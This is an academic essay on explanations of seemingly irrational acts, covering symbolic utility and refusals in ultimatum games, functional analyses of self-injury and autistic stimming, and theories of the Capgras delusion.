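*DV* = *Wc* × *CEU* + *We* × *EEU* + *Ws* × *SU*

*CEU* is the causal expected utility, which counts the outcomes the act is likely to bring about. *EEU* is the evidential expected utility, which counts the outcomes the act makes it reasonable to expect, even if the act does not cause them. *SU* is the symbolic utility. Each *W* is the weight the person gives to its term. A person should choose the act with the highest decision value.

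Nozick applied the formula to the prisoner's dilemma, but it also works for an offer of 2 coins out of 10. Suppose the responder thinks that people who refuse such offers tend to get better terms elsewhere, but that refusing this one will not improve her own. She also sees refusal as standing up for herself and acceptance as mildly humiliating. With invented numbers, her choice might look like this.

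| Term | Weight | Accept 2 coins | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: the coins she receives | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidential: what her choice indicates about her other bargains | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic: what her choice stands for | 0.3 | −1 | 3 |
| Decision value | | 0.7 | 1.1 |

She refuses, but she would accept 3 coins if the other numbers stayed the same, because the decision value of accepting would rise to 1.2. In practice the symbolic numbers would probably change too. Nozick says that what an act stands for depends on all the available options, and 2 coins are more insulting from someone who could have offered 5. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes a similar view, in which the responder takes a low offer as an insult because the proposer must have thought she would accept it.

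### A term that could explain anything

This calculation is too flexible, because an observer can choose the symbolic values after seeing what the responder does. With the weights in the table, she will refuse 2 coins if refusing is worth at least 2.7 more to her symbolically than accepting. The observer can say the difference was 4 if she refuses and 1 if she accepts. Symbolic value could even favour accepting, since Nozick allows that a player might value the selfish choice as a symbol of being rational and unsentimental. He also admits that his formula gives little guidance until somebody specifies the weights, and says he would welcome a theory that does so.

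Ordinary decision theory has a milder form of the same problem. One question Buchak (2009) takes from the book she reviews in *Decision Theory and Rationality* is how finely to distinguish the possible outcomes of a choice. If "2 coins" and "2 coins after an insult" count as different outcomes, a theory with no symbolic term can also make any refusal rational. Nozick could fairly say that his version at least shows where the extra value comes in, but that does not make it easier to test.

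An observer can test such an explanation by fixing its numbers in one game and using them to predict behaviour in another. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt did something like this with a dislike of inequality. In their model, a responder who gets *x* while the proposer gets a larger sum *y* values the result at *x* − *α*(*y* − *x*), where *α* measures how much she minds being behind. An offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 6*α* to her, so she will refuse it if *α* is more than one third. She will refuse 4 out of 10 only if *α* is more than 2.

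Suppose that the proposer keeps his 8 coins even if she refuses. Economists call this an impunity game. Refusing leaves her with nothing and him with 8, an outcome she values at −8*α*. This is always worse than the 2 − 6*α* she gets from accepting, so she should accept, however much she hates inequality. People who refuse because of what refusing stands for might still refuse here, and so might people who are too angry to care about the result.

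### Giving responders something else to do

If people refuse offers in order to express something, giving them a cheaper way to express it should reduce refusals. Nozick recommended more generally that a rational person whose symbolic act has terrible consequences should look for another act that is nearly as satisfying but doesn't have them.

Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, compared two versions of the ultimatum game. In one, responders could send the proposer a message about their feelings at the same time as their decision. In the other, they could only accept or refuse. Responders refused unfair offers significantly less often when they could send a message. Xiao and Houser concluded that people may use costly punishment partly to express negative emotions.

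The result does not show whether responders wanted the proposer to hear their complaint or only wanted to let it out. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where players could punish their partners. Players punished less when they told their partner how they felt, but not when they expressed their feelings privately. A 2020 study by Molnar and colleagues, described in *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, supports this. Participants were willing to choose a milder punishment if the person being punished would read the reason for it.

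A player who wants the proposer to know what she thinks of him is trying to achieve something as well as express it. On this evidence, the symbolic and literal readings differ less than they seem to. A responder can refuse an offer to tell the proposer off, and she has less reason to pay 2 coins for that if she can do it for free.

### When refusing does not hurt the proposer

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) used an impunity game, in which responders who refuse an offer lose their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Responders refused 30–40% of unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where the proposer did not learn of the refusal. Refusing in that version made the result less equal without punishing the proposer or sending them a message.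 Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger and moral disgust make people ignore the immediate consequences of their actions. This could benefit them in the long run by giving them a reputation for integrity.

This is the useful-temper argument again, with evolution or upbringing in place of the drug. It is a functional reading rather than a policy reading, because the angry person does not refuse to protect her reputation. Supporting it requires evidence that the temper benefits the people who have it and that they have it because of that benefit. An experiment on refusals alone cannot show either.

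A later study, *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, objected that the private game had not guaranteed anonymity well enough. Some responders might have rejected offers to protect their reputations with whoever could see their choices. The study used stricter anonymity and still attributed some refusals to negative emotion.

Buskens and his colleagues found almost no such refusals. They recruited 156 students at Utrecht University for ten sessions, and each responder played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game and 24 of the impunity game, in blocks of twelve. Proposers could offer only an equal split or one that gave the responder 20%, and they did not know which game they were playing, so they had no reason to be greedier in one than in the other. In earlier experiments, low offers were sometimes more common in the impunity game, so responders there may have got used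 to them.

| Game | What refusing 2 coins out of 10 does | Refusals in Yamagishi and colleagues | Refusals in Buskens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8 | 60–70% | 33.3% |
| Impunity, with the proposer told | Costs the responder 2 and shows the proposer she objects | 30–40% | No such game |
| Impunity, in private | Costs the responder 2 and has no effect on the proposer | Close to 30–40% | 6.5% |

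(The unfair offers that Yamagishi and his colleagues used were not necessarily 2 out of 10.)

The responders in Utrecht reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they nearly always accepted, than in the ultimatum game. Their average anger in the impunity game was still only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers also recorded the activity of the frown muscles in four responders per session. Responders frowned very slightly more at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict refusal. Their choices in a separate test, where they divided points between themselves and somebody else, did predict it. Those who cared about the other person's share refused 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27% for those who cared mostly about their own.

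These results count heavily against the idea that responders are too angry to think about consequences, at least in this experiment. Responders paid 2 coins to take 8 away from an unfair proposer, and mostly would not pay when he lost nothing. That is what we would expect if they wanted to punish him or make the payoffs equal. Buskens and his colleagues tentatively favour the punishment explanation, because responders still seemed angry after a refusal left both players with nothing. But the players reported their feelings only after all the rounds, and some may have adjusted their memories to fit what they had done.

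The two research groups' refusal rates in the private game still differ by a factor of about five. Yamagishi and his colleagues had argued that an earlier experiment found few refusals because it did not use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and his colleagues did use those words, so the wording cannot explain their low refusal rate. They suspect that the procedures in the three earlier studies made players doubt whether the proposers were real. In one of those studies, responders said in advance what they would do with each possible offer, and in the other two the experimenters controlled how many unfair offers people saw.

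Repetition could also account for some of the difference. Each responder in Utrecht saw about ten unfair offers in the impunity game. Nozick points out that the value of expressing something can depend on how recently one has expressed it, so a person who would refuse once on principle might not do it ten times. If so, responders would have refused more often in the first few impunity rounds than in the later ones, which an average over all the rounds would hide. This explanation would be wrong if the refusal rate was 6.5% from the start.

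Feelings other than anger might also lead people to refuse. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people with a generally positive outlook refused more unfair offers, and people with a more negative one refused fewer. This counts against the view that refusers have failed to control a bad mood. The researchers suggest that cheerful people think they deserve better. A responder with that view of herself might refuse even if nobody else could learn of it, though the study did not test this.

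### Offers that are too generous

Most of these experiments used students in rich countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) compared fifteen small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was only 26%, and responders refused just one of the ten offers that gave them 20% or less. The Machiguenga do not seem to have thought that a stranger owed them a share. A student who refuses 2 coins may want money as much as a Machiguenga woman who accepts them, but only the student feels cheated.

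The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused some offers of more than half. Neither anger at unfairness nor a dislike of being behind can explain turning down 6 coins out of 10. Henrich and his colleagues attribute these refusals to local customs of giving. In these societies, a person who accepts a large unrequested gift takes on a debt that the giver can call in at any time, and is in a subordinate position until he repays it, so refusing such gifts is a sensible policy in everyday life.

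In an anonymous game no proposer could collect the debt, so these responders lost money by following the policy there. They may have applied it out of habit, doubted that the game was really anonymous, or disliked being in debt even to a stranger. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by letting a machine choose the offers, since nobody would owe the machine a favour. Responders who were worried about a debt should then accept the 6 coins, while those who refused large gifts purely out of habit might still refuse.

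## Self-injury and repetitive movement: functions found by experiment and what people say themselves

An experimenter can investigate why a responder refuses money by changing one feature of the game and seeing whether she still refuses. Psychologists use the same method with people who injure themselves and often cannot say why. Most participants in this research have developmental disabilities, such as autism or an intellectual disability, and many speak little or not at all.

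For much of the twentieth century, doctors and institution staff often treated self-injury in the people they cared for as a symptom without a purpose. They could not see what the person gained, the person gave no reason, and the diagnosis seemed to explain everything. But a diagnosis stays the same all day, so it alone cannot explain why someone injures himself many times in the morning and not at all in the afternoon.

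By 1977 the psychologist Edward Carr could list several hypotheses about self-injury. It might get attention, end an unpleasant demand, provide stimulation or result from a physical disorder. Psychoanalysts had suggested that it relieved guilt. Symbolic explanations like this are still offered for other patients. *Self-injurious behavior* (Rao, Sudarshan and Begum, 2008), which is about people in a general hospital, suggests that the part of the body a patient injures can have a symbolic meaning for that patient. Any of these hypotheses could be true of some people, so clinicians needed a way to find out which was true of each patient.

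### Changing what follows the behaviour

In *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury* (1994, first published in 1982), Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues observed nine people with developmental disabilities in repeated 15-minute sessions and varied what happened before and after the self-injury.

| Condition | What happens in the session | What follows self-injury | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
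| Attention | An adult reads and leaves the participant with some toys | The adult expresses concern | Attention keeps the behaviour going |
| Task | An adult sets learning tasks | The task stops for a short time | Escape keeps it going |
| Alone | The participant has no toys or company | Nothing | The behaviour supplies its own reward |
| Play | An adult offers toys and friendly attention, and sets no tasks | Nothing | (This condition is for comparison) |

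Each participant went through the conditions repeatedly, so the researchers could compare the same person's behaviour across conditions. If his rate of self-injury rose every time the same condition returned, one bad day could not explain it. The results varied a great deal, but six of the nine participants consistently injured themselves more in one type of condition. That condition was not the same for all six, so no single explanation would have covered them.

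An obvious drawback of the method is that the experimenters briefly reward self-injury to learn whether the reward matters. Doctors examined the participants beforehand and set limits at which a session had to stop.

A clinician can avoid this drawback by watching the person in daily life and noting what usually follows the behaviour. Contreras, Tate and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis*, examined 48 studies that used both methods and found that observation gave exactly the same answer as the experiment in only 50% of comparisons. One likely reason is that adults hurry to a child who is hurting himself, so an observer sees attention follow the behaviour even if the child would rather be left alone. They also found that observation was better at ruling a function out than at identifying one, which makes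 sense because a consequence that never follows the behaviour cannot be keeping it going.

### Escape or distress

Suppose a girl injures herself mostly during lessons, and her teacher stops the lesson when she does. A functional explanation is that the breaks keep the behaviour going. Another is that lessons upset her, and she injures herself when she is upset whether or not she gets a break. Both explanations predict a high rate of self-injury in the task condition, so the adults have to change something else to find out which is right.

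| What the adults change | If breaks keep the behaviour going | If she is only reacting to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| They stop giving lessons | It falls | It falls |
| They give frequent breaks, whatever she does | It falls | It probably falls |
| They let her ask for a break with a switch | It falls and she uses the switch | It may fall, because she spends less time in lessons |
| They carry on with the lesson when she injures herself | It falls, perhaps after rising at first | It stays high |

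Steege and colleagues (1990), in *Use of negative reinforcement in the treatment of self-injurious behavior*, tried the switch with two children who injured themselves while adults were grooming them. Pressing it gave the child a short break, and both children almost stopped injuring themselves. The result is stronger evidence that the switch helped than of why the children injured themselves, because a child who gets more breaks also has less to be upset about.

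The last row of the table distinguishes between the two explanations. In *What makes extinction work*, Iwata, Pace and colleagues (1994) studied three children who injured themselves in the same way for different reasons. One child's behaviour brought attention from adults, another's brought escape from educational tasks, and the third's seemed to provide its own sensory reward. The researchers tried several forms of extinction, which means withholding the reward that has kept a behaviour going. Each child's self-injury fell only when they withheld the reward that earlier tests had identified for that child.

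Ignoring the behaviour, which would be many adults' initial idea, suits only the first child. A teacher who turns away from the second child gives him the break from work that he has been getting all along. He improved when the tasks continued, which we would not expect if he had only been reacting to them. The researchers withdrew the treatment and then brought it back to guard against the possibility that he had got used to the work.

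These experiments also show the feedback loop that Elster required of a functional explanation and that Moore could not show for the cracked bones. When a child gets a break after injuring himself, he becomes more likely to injure himself in the next lesson.

### The 152 cases

*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata, Pace and colleagues, 1994) summarised eleven years of such assessments, covering 152 people and about 4,000 sessions. Each person had an average of 26 sessions, totalling six and a half hours.

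| What kept self-injury going | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations | 58 | 38.1% |
| Attention, food or objects | 40 | 26.3% |
| The behaviour's own sensory effects | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5.3% |
| No clear pattern | 7 | 4.6% |

Self-injury had a single, social function in nearly two thirds of cases. In about a quarter, it continued without other people reinforcing it, which psychologists call automatic reinforcement. They usually infer this by elimination, because the person injures himself when alone or at a similar rate in every condition, so they still do not know whether the behaviour produces a pleasant sensation or dulls a pain. Illness can affect the social cases too. Clinicians have seen escape behaviour increase when a person had an ear infection, so a doctor should look for pain even after an experiment has found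 a function.

The share of cases with each function depends on whom researchers test and what they test for. *Behavioral Assessment and Treatment via Telehealth for Children with Autism* reports results for 147 children with various problem behaviours. Getting objects or food was a function for 66.7% of them and escape for 56.5%, while only 0.7% showed automatic reinforcement. Some children had more than one function. Melanson and Fahmie (2023), in *Functional analysis of problem behavior*, reviewed 1,333 analyses from the decade up to May 2022. They found more studies that tested whether the behaviour brought objects, and more results with several functions, than earlier reviews had.

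The two changes may be related, since a test can find only the functions it includes. A test can also create a new function. If an adult takes away a boy's toy and returns it whenever he injures himself, the boy may learn to injure himself to get the toy back, even if he never did so for that reason at home.

### What treatment achieves

Once clinicians know the function, they usually use functional communication training, which teaches the person another way to get the same thing, such as handing over a card to ask for a break. In 2025, *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* reported on 38 treatments that combined this training with extinction and then made people wait longer for what they asked for. Severe challenging behaviour, which includes more than self-injury, fell by a clinically significant amount in 32 of them (84%).

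*Meta-analysis of single-case treatment effects on self-injurious behavior*, which combines 137 studies of 245 people, calls treatment "highly effective" overall. It covers many kinds of treatment, so it does not show how much it helps to find the function of the behaviour first. Studies that have compared treatments based on the function with other treatments in the same people suggest that it helps a good deal. But most of these studies include only a few people, and researchers are more likely to publish a treatment that worked.

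A treatment that works in a published study may not help many people elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of Treatment for Self-Injurious Behavior in Children and Adolescents* (2024), which reviews research from 2011 to 2021, notes that self-injury among young people with developmental disabilities has not become less common, even though effective treatments exist. In the telehealth projects, only 97 of the 199 enrolled participants completed the whole programme.

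The behaviour can also return if adults stop answering the new requests. In *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, every version of communication training reduced destructive behaviour, and the experimenters then stopped rewarding the requests to see how much of it came back. If the behaviour serves to get a break, a relapse would be unsurprising, because the training gives people a better way to get breaks but doesn't make them want breaks any less.

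### A consequence is not yet a goal

The function these experiments identify may not be the person's motive. A boy whose self-injury gets him out of lessons may be trying to get out of them, or breaks may have strengthened the behaviour without his ever thinking about them. If he has a switch that gets him a break, and he presses it when lessons start but not during play, that is some evidence that he wants the break. It does not show that he used to injure himself in order to get one.

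Some people seem to be trying not to injure themselves. According to *The Prevalence and Correlates of Self-restraint* (2024), more than a third of people with autism or an intellectual disability restrain their own movements, for example by wrapping their arms in their clothes. Those who do are somewhat more likely to injure themselves, but the correlation is weak (0.21), and some people may simply find restraint comfortable. Still, if a man holds his own arms still, the reward for moving them is a poor guide to what he wants overall.

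People who can speak about their self-injury sometimes describe this kind of conflict. *Self-reported explanations for self-injury by people with intellectual disabilities*, a review of interview studies, includes one in which Robert Didden and colleagues interviewed ten adults with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition. The adults gave itching, nerves, teasing, loss and boredom as reasons, and one said that the behaviour belonged to the syndrome and would not disappear. They also spoke of guilt and shame. They mostly explained what set the behaviour off and said little about what they hoped to gain.

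### What autistic adults say about stimming

Many autistic people flap their hands, rock, spin or repeat sounds, and many of them call this stimming. It is usually harmless, but to observers it has often seemed as pointless as self-injury. Since the first accounts of autism, clinicians have described it as self-stimulation that shuts out the world and interferes with attention. Some researchers have assumed that it is voluntary and its motive asocial.

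Kapp, Steward and colleagues (2019), in *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’*, asked 31 autistic adults in England about repetitive movements, or stimming. The participants were twenty men, ten women and one non-binary person, aged 21 to 56. Nineteen gave interviews and twelve joined one of two focus groups. Two of the researchers are autistic.

Most participants said stimming calmed them. Noise, crowds or racing thoughts produced a feeling too strong to contain, and a rhythmic movement reduced it. One participant, Rebecca, said she stimmed when she was very happy or excited as well as when she was anxious. Two others said their hands were open and their arms stretched out when they flapped from happiness, but stayed lower and closer to the body when they were distressed. Luke, who rotated his wrist, said the rhythm slowed his thoughts so that they did not all arrive at once.

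The observers were partly right, since several participants did use stimming to shut things out, but wrong to assume that this meant a lack of interest. Max kept half closing his eyes during his interview because it helped him concentrate on the conversation, and he did the same when he danced so that he could follow his partner's lead. *Towards a concept of embodied autonomy* describes how easily a busy observer can make this mistake. A doctor running 45 minutes late explains a treatment to Seb, an autistic patient who has been sitting in a noisy waiting room. Seb flaps his arm, the doctor presses him for an answer, and Seb's movements get stronger. If Seb is trying to cope with too much information, the doctor is adding to it by pressing him.

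An experiment like Iwata's would probably class most stimming as automatic reinforcement, because people do it when they are alone. The participants' accounts suggest what the reward is and show that a function can turn into a motive. Many participants said that stimming began without their noticing, so they can hardly have started it to calm down. But Sally learned from online videos that it could soothe her, and she began waving her hands in crowded lifts to prevent panic attacks. Sam sometimes stimmed for a different reason, to annoy the staff where he lived.

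People can be wrong about why they do things, and Kapp and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became calmer. Their findings do match an earlier online survey they cite, in which 72% of 100 autistic adults said they stimmed to reduce anxiety and 69% to calm down. A more serious limit is that nobody in the interviews had a severe intellectual disability or very little language. Many of the people in the functional analyses did, and we can't assume they would have given the same account.

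### Should anyone try to stop it?

Of the 100 people in that survey, 72 had been told not to stim. Some therapists have trained autistic children to keep their hands still, which critics call "quiet hands". The critics object that this takes away a means of coping without reducing the noise or anxiety, and that it interferes with people's control over their own bodies to make them look more normal. Participants who could hold back their movements said it took effort, and Rose said it left her "more on edge". She called it abuse to train children out of stimming when they were trying to calm themselves, but she had told her own students to hide their movements if they didn't want to look different.

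Clinicians who treat self-injury reply that leaving it alone can also cause harm, because it can do lasting damage to a person's health and keep them out of school and away from other people. The meta-analysis of 245 people recommends rewarding other behaviour in every case, and adding overcorrection, in which the person has to practise or repair something after the behaviour, only if rewards have failed or the danger is immediate. The clinicians' reply is a good one for self-injury, and the autistic adults mostly accepted it. They did not want to keep movements that hurt them, and Claire thought others could reasonably object to a movement that harmed or annoyed somebody else.

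The reply doesn't justify suppressing harmless movements. The usual argument for suppressing them is that stimming attracts stigma, which worries many parents. The stigma is real, since several participants had started hiding their movements at secondary school. But the harm comes from other people's reactions, and suppression puts the burden of preventing it on the autistic person. One participant's wife helped him write an email to his colleagues explaining his stimming. He worried less about it afterwards and got more work done.

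The critics' objection also applies to part of the treatment for self-injury. A teacher who continues a lesson until a child gives up trying to escape may stop the behaviour without asking whether the lesson was too hard, too loud or too long. Teaching the child to ask for a break avoids this problem if somebody listens. Luke worked long hours supporting autistic people in a care home, and at noisy mealtimes his free hand would start to circle by itself. He explained this to the people he worked with and asked for more breaks.

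## The Capgras delusion: a belief that resists rational explanation

Luke could explain why his hand circled at mealtimes, and his explanation made the movement look sensible. People with the Capgras delusion can also explain what they think is happening, but their explanation is itself puzzling. They believe that a double has replaced someone close to them, usually a partner or relative.

The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and a colleague described the best-known early case in 1923. Their patient, Madame M., thought that doubles had replaced her husband, her children and her neighbours. According to Ellis and Lewis (2001), she also thought that new doubles kept replacing the old ones, eighty times in her husband's case.

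Many patients seem calmer than they should be if they believe an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a Brazilian man of 30 who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He had recovered his speech and seemed alert and intelligent, but he said of his father, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father". When the researchers asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that it was surprising and suggested that his father might have paid the man to look after him. Other patients call their wife a stranger but never look for the missing wife or ring the police.

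Some patients do act on the belief. A British teacher, Alan Davies, came to think that his wife had died in a car crash and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable with her and successfully sued the other driver for his distress. Psychiatrists have often described Capgras patients as dangerous, but they relied on published case reports, which probably overrepresent dramatic cases. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) reports 34 clear cases from the records of a London mental health service. Fourteen patients thought the impostor meant harm and six had been verbally hostile, but there was no record of physical violence.

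### Mixed feelings or empty words

On the psychodynamic reading, the delusion is a disguised expression of mixed feelings. A daughter who loves and hates her father cannot admit the hatred, so she directs it at a double and keeps her real father blameless. In 1924 Capgras and another colleague interpreted a young woman's belief that her father was an impostor as a way of hiding from herself her incestuous desire for him. On this reading, the impostor symbolises something the patient feels, but the delusion also has the function of sparing her guilt.

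Ellis and Lewis think this reading is hard to sustain because the delusion can follow a brain injury or poisoning. This is not decisive, since an injury might weaken a person's control over feelings he already had. Better evidence against the reading is that DS never took either parent for an impostor on the telephone, and mixed feelings about a father do not disappear during a call. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, 2001) reports the opposite case, a delusion about voices. DS also said at one point that there were two Panamas, and other patients believe that someone has swapped their tools or ornaments for near-exact copies. An observer can find mixed feelings in almost any family, so finding them in a patient's family is very weak evidence for this reading.

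Another way to remove the puzzle is to deny that patients believe what they say. The psychiatrist German Berrios called delusions "empty speech acts", and some philosophers have compared them to imaginings. Either view would explain why a man can call his wife a stranger and still eat the dinner she cooks. Psychiatrists call this split between what patients say and what they do "double bookkeeping".

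DS seems to have meant what he said. His father once walked into his room and said that he was the real father, and that the man DS had been living with was an impostor whom he had sent away to China. DS then told the researchers that his father had brought him to the clinic and that the other man had gone back to China. A week later he said the impostor had returned. If DS had only been uttering words, news about the impostor's whereabouts should not have affected what he said next.

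### A familiar face without the feeling

The two remaining explanations start from a strange experience. People with prosopagnosia cannot consciously recognise faces they used to know, but some of them still respond to those faces physically. Their skin conducts electricity slightly better because emotional arousal brings sweat closer to the surface. In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that Capgras patients have the reverse problem, recognising a face but lacking the emotional response to it, so that a man's wife looks right but feels like a stranger. Ellis and Young predicted that these patients' skin conductance would not rise more for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones.

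Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested the prediction on five Capgras patients, five other psychiatric patients and five healthy members of the public. Both comparison groups responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients responded to a repeated loud tone as much as the healthy participants did, so they had not stopped responding to everything.

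Hirstein and Ramachandran compared DS with six undergraduates. Five of the undergraduates responded significantly more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but DS did not in any of his three sessions. His average responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces were 0.12 and 0.03 microsiemens in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. Each session included only three to seven familiar faces, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Undergraduates are also a poor comparison group for a man with a serious brain injury.

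*Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) counts four studies with this result, including these two. Another of the four, *Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces* (Ellis, Lewis and colleagues), concerned a single patient. Their results agree, but the studies tested very few people.

DS's familiar faces included Bill Clinton and Albert Einstein, whom he recognised and did not call impostors. This is some evidence against the idea that patients respond weakly because they already think they are looking at a stranger, though the published averages combine the famous faces with those of his relatives. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that people expect to feel warmth only when they see someone they love, so DS would not have noticed its absence when he looked at Clinton.

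The missing emotional response cannot explain every case. Seven of the 34 London patients misidentified people outside their family, and one of them thought that impostors had replaced the population of Great Britain. Some of these seven may still fit the theory, because friends and neighbours are familiar too, but nobody expects to have that response to everyone in the country.

### What the missing feeling justifies

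The psychologist Brendan Maher argued in 1974 that a delusion is a hypothesis to explain an unusual experience. He thought patients reach it by reasoning that is "essentially indistinguishable" from that of other people, including scientists. If so, the fault is in the experience, and anyone who had the same experience might reach the same conclusion.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough check on this. Suppose a man starts by thinking there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the woman in his kitchen is a double. If she is a double, the probability that he will have no feeling of familiarity is 0.9. If she is his wife, it is 0.001. When the feeling is missing, the probability that she is a double is

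(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. The experience has made a double nearly 900 times more likely, but he should still be 99% sure that she is his wife. To make it an even bet, the feeling would have to be missing with his real wife only about nine times in a million.

He has the same experience the next day. This adds almost no evidence, because a brain injury that removes the feeling on Monday will also remove it on Tuesday. If he mistakenly counted the second experience as independent evidence, the probability of a double would rise to 89%. If a doctor later explains his injury to him, the missing feeling becomes as likely with his wife as with a double, and the probability of a double falls back to 1 in 100,000. On these figures, Maher may be right about what gives patients the idea, but normal reasoning would not lead them to believe it.

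Coltheart and colleagues reach the opposite result because they start from a much higher probability that the wife is an impostor. McKay objects in *Delusional Inference* that a man who put this probability at 1 in 100, and saw his wife once a day, would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries a figure equal to one impostor in ten years, which he still considers too high.

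| Source of the figures | Initial chance of a double | Chance of no feeling if she is a double | Chance of no feeling if she is his wife | Resulting chance of a double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation above | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9% |
| McKay | 0.00027 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 21% |
| Coltheart and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 91% |

McKay accepts that a strong enough experience could outweigh even a tiny initial probability. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the model shows only how the belief could be a rational response.

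Coltheart and colleagues also think the whole inference is unconscious. People do not notice their autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heartbeat, so the first thing the patient is aware of is the thought "That isn't my wife". *On abductive inference and delusional belief* replies that the patient's experience still has a role in the explanation. Young, in *Amending the revisionist model*, distinguishes a belief that explains an experience from one that endorses it. If the patient already sees the woman as an impostor, he only has to accept his experience as accurate. He would still need a reason to trust it, just as someone who sees a straight stick look bent in water needs a reason to think it is bent.

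### A second fault

Some people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes also lack the stronger response to familiar faces, yet they still know their families. So the missing response does not seem to be enough to cause the delusion. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* points out that people with tinnitus or a phantom limb have equally compelling false experiences but have no difficulty rejecting them.

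According to the two-factor theory, Capgras patients have a second fault, which affects how they evaluate beliefs. The missing response prompts the idea of a double, and the second fault prevents the patient from rejecting it. In Coltheart and colleagues' version, both groups of patients conclude at first that the woman is a stranger. Then friends vouch for her, she is wearing the right wedding ring, and she knows things that only the patient's wife could know. The ventromedial patients take this evidence into account and change their minds, but the Capgras patients disregard it or explain it away. Coltheart and colleagues admit they have no evidence that the ventromedial patients ever held the belief.

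McKay finds two more problems. One is that the second fault would have to appear after the first, because a patient who already could not take in new evidence would not have adopted the belief in response to the missing feeling. The other is that such a patient should also be unable to learn that the government or the weather has changed. Coltheart and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that the ability to revise beliefs is only weakened. They cite a woman, paralysed on her left side by a stroke, who believed that her left arm was her mother's. After doctors ran ice water into her left ear, which stimulates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged the arm as her own, but the delusion was back two hours later.

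McKay himself proposes that the patient gives too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to how likely it was beforehand. In his model, a small bias of this kind is enough to raise the 21% in the table to 91%. It can also explain why the friends' assurances fail. Suppose they are 90 times more likely to vouch for the woman if she really is his wife, while the missing feeling is 900 times more likely if she is a double. A patient who ignored the initial probabilities would still favour a double by ten to one. Someone who gave them full weight would put the chance of a double at about 1 in 10,000.

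This avoids the problem of timing, because the patient can have had the bias all along. But we need evidence other than the delusion itself that patients evaluate beliefs badly, or the explanation is circular. McKay mentions an experiment in which people with and without delusions had to guess whether beads came from a jar with 85 red and 15 yellow beads or from one with the opposite mix. Nearly half of the deluded participants decided after a single bead. If the jars are equally likely, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, so deciding so early need not be a mistake.

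Other critics doubt that the second fault exists. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that one factor should be the default explanation and that the proposed reasoning faults do not show anything pathological. A defender of one factor could also say that the ventromedial patients have a different experience from Capgras patients, because two people with the same skin response need not feel the same thing. In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott thinks that Bayesian models leave out an earlier abnormality, which is that Capgras patients regard as possible some things that most people would never consider, such as a spouse being replaced by a double.

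The two-factor theory still gives the best account of patients like DS, who have one main delusion after a brain injury. It is less clear that the theory covers most of the people psychiatrists see, since 25 of the 34 London patients had other delusions too. Coltheart and colleagues suspect damage on the right side of the frontal lobe. The London brain scans showed no tendency towards the right, but only seven patients had scans on record.

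### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson, who helped to develop the principle of charity, argued in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) that an observer can identify an irrational thought only against a largely rational background. DS fits this well, because to understand him as saying that his father is an impostor, we have to assume he knows what a father is, that an impostor looks like the person he imitates, and that people will look after an invalid for money. If he were wrong about all of these, we could not tell what he was mistaken about. There is less of this rational background in the 13 London patients whose thoughts were so disconnected that clinicians recorded a thought disorder.

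Davidson also argued that irrationality involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes. This often happens between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your desire to see the flower but is not your reason for wanting to see it. Davidson thought the same could happen within one person if the mind has partly independent divisions, each with its own fairly consistent beliefs and desires. A wish in one division can then cause a belief in another without supporting it.

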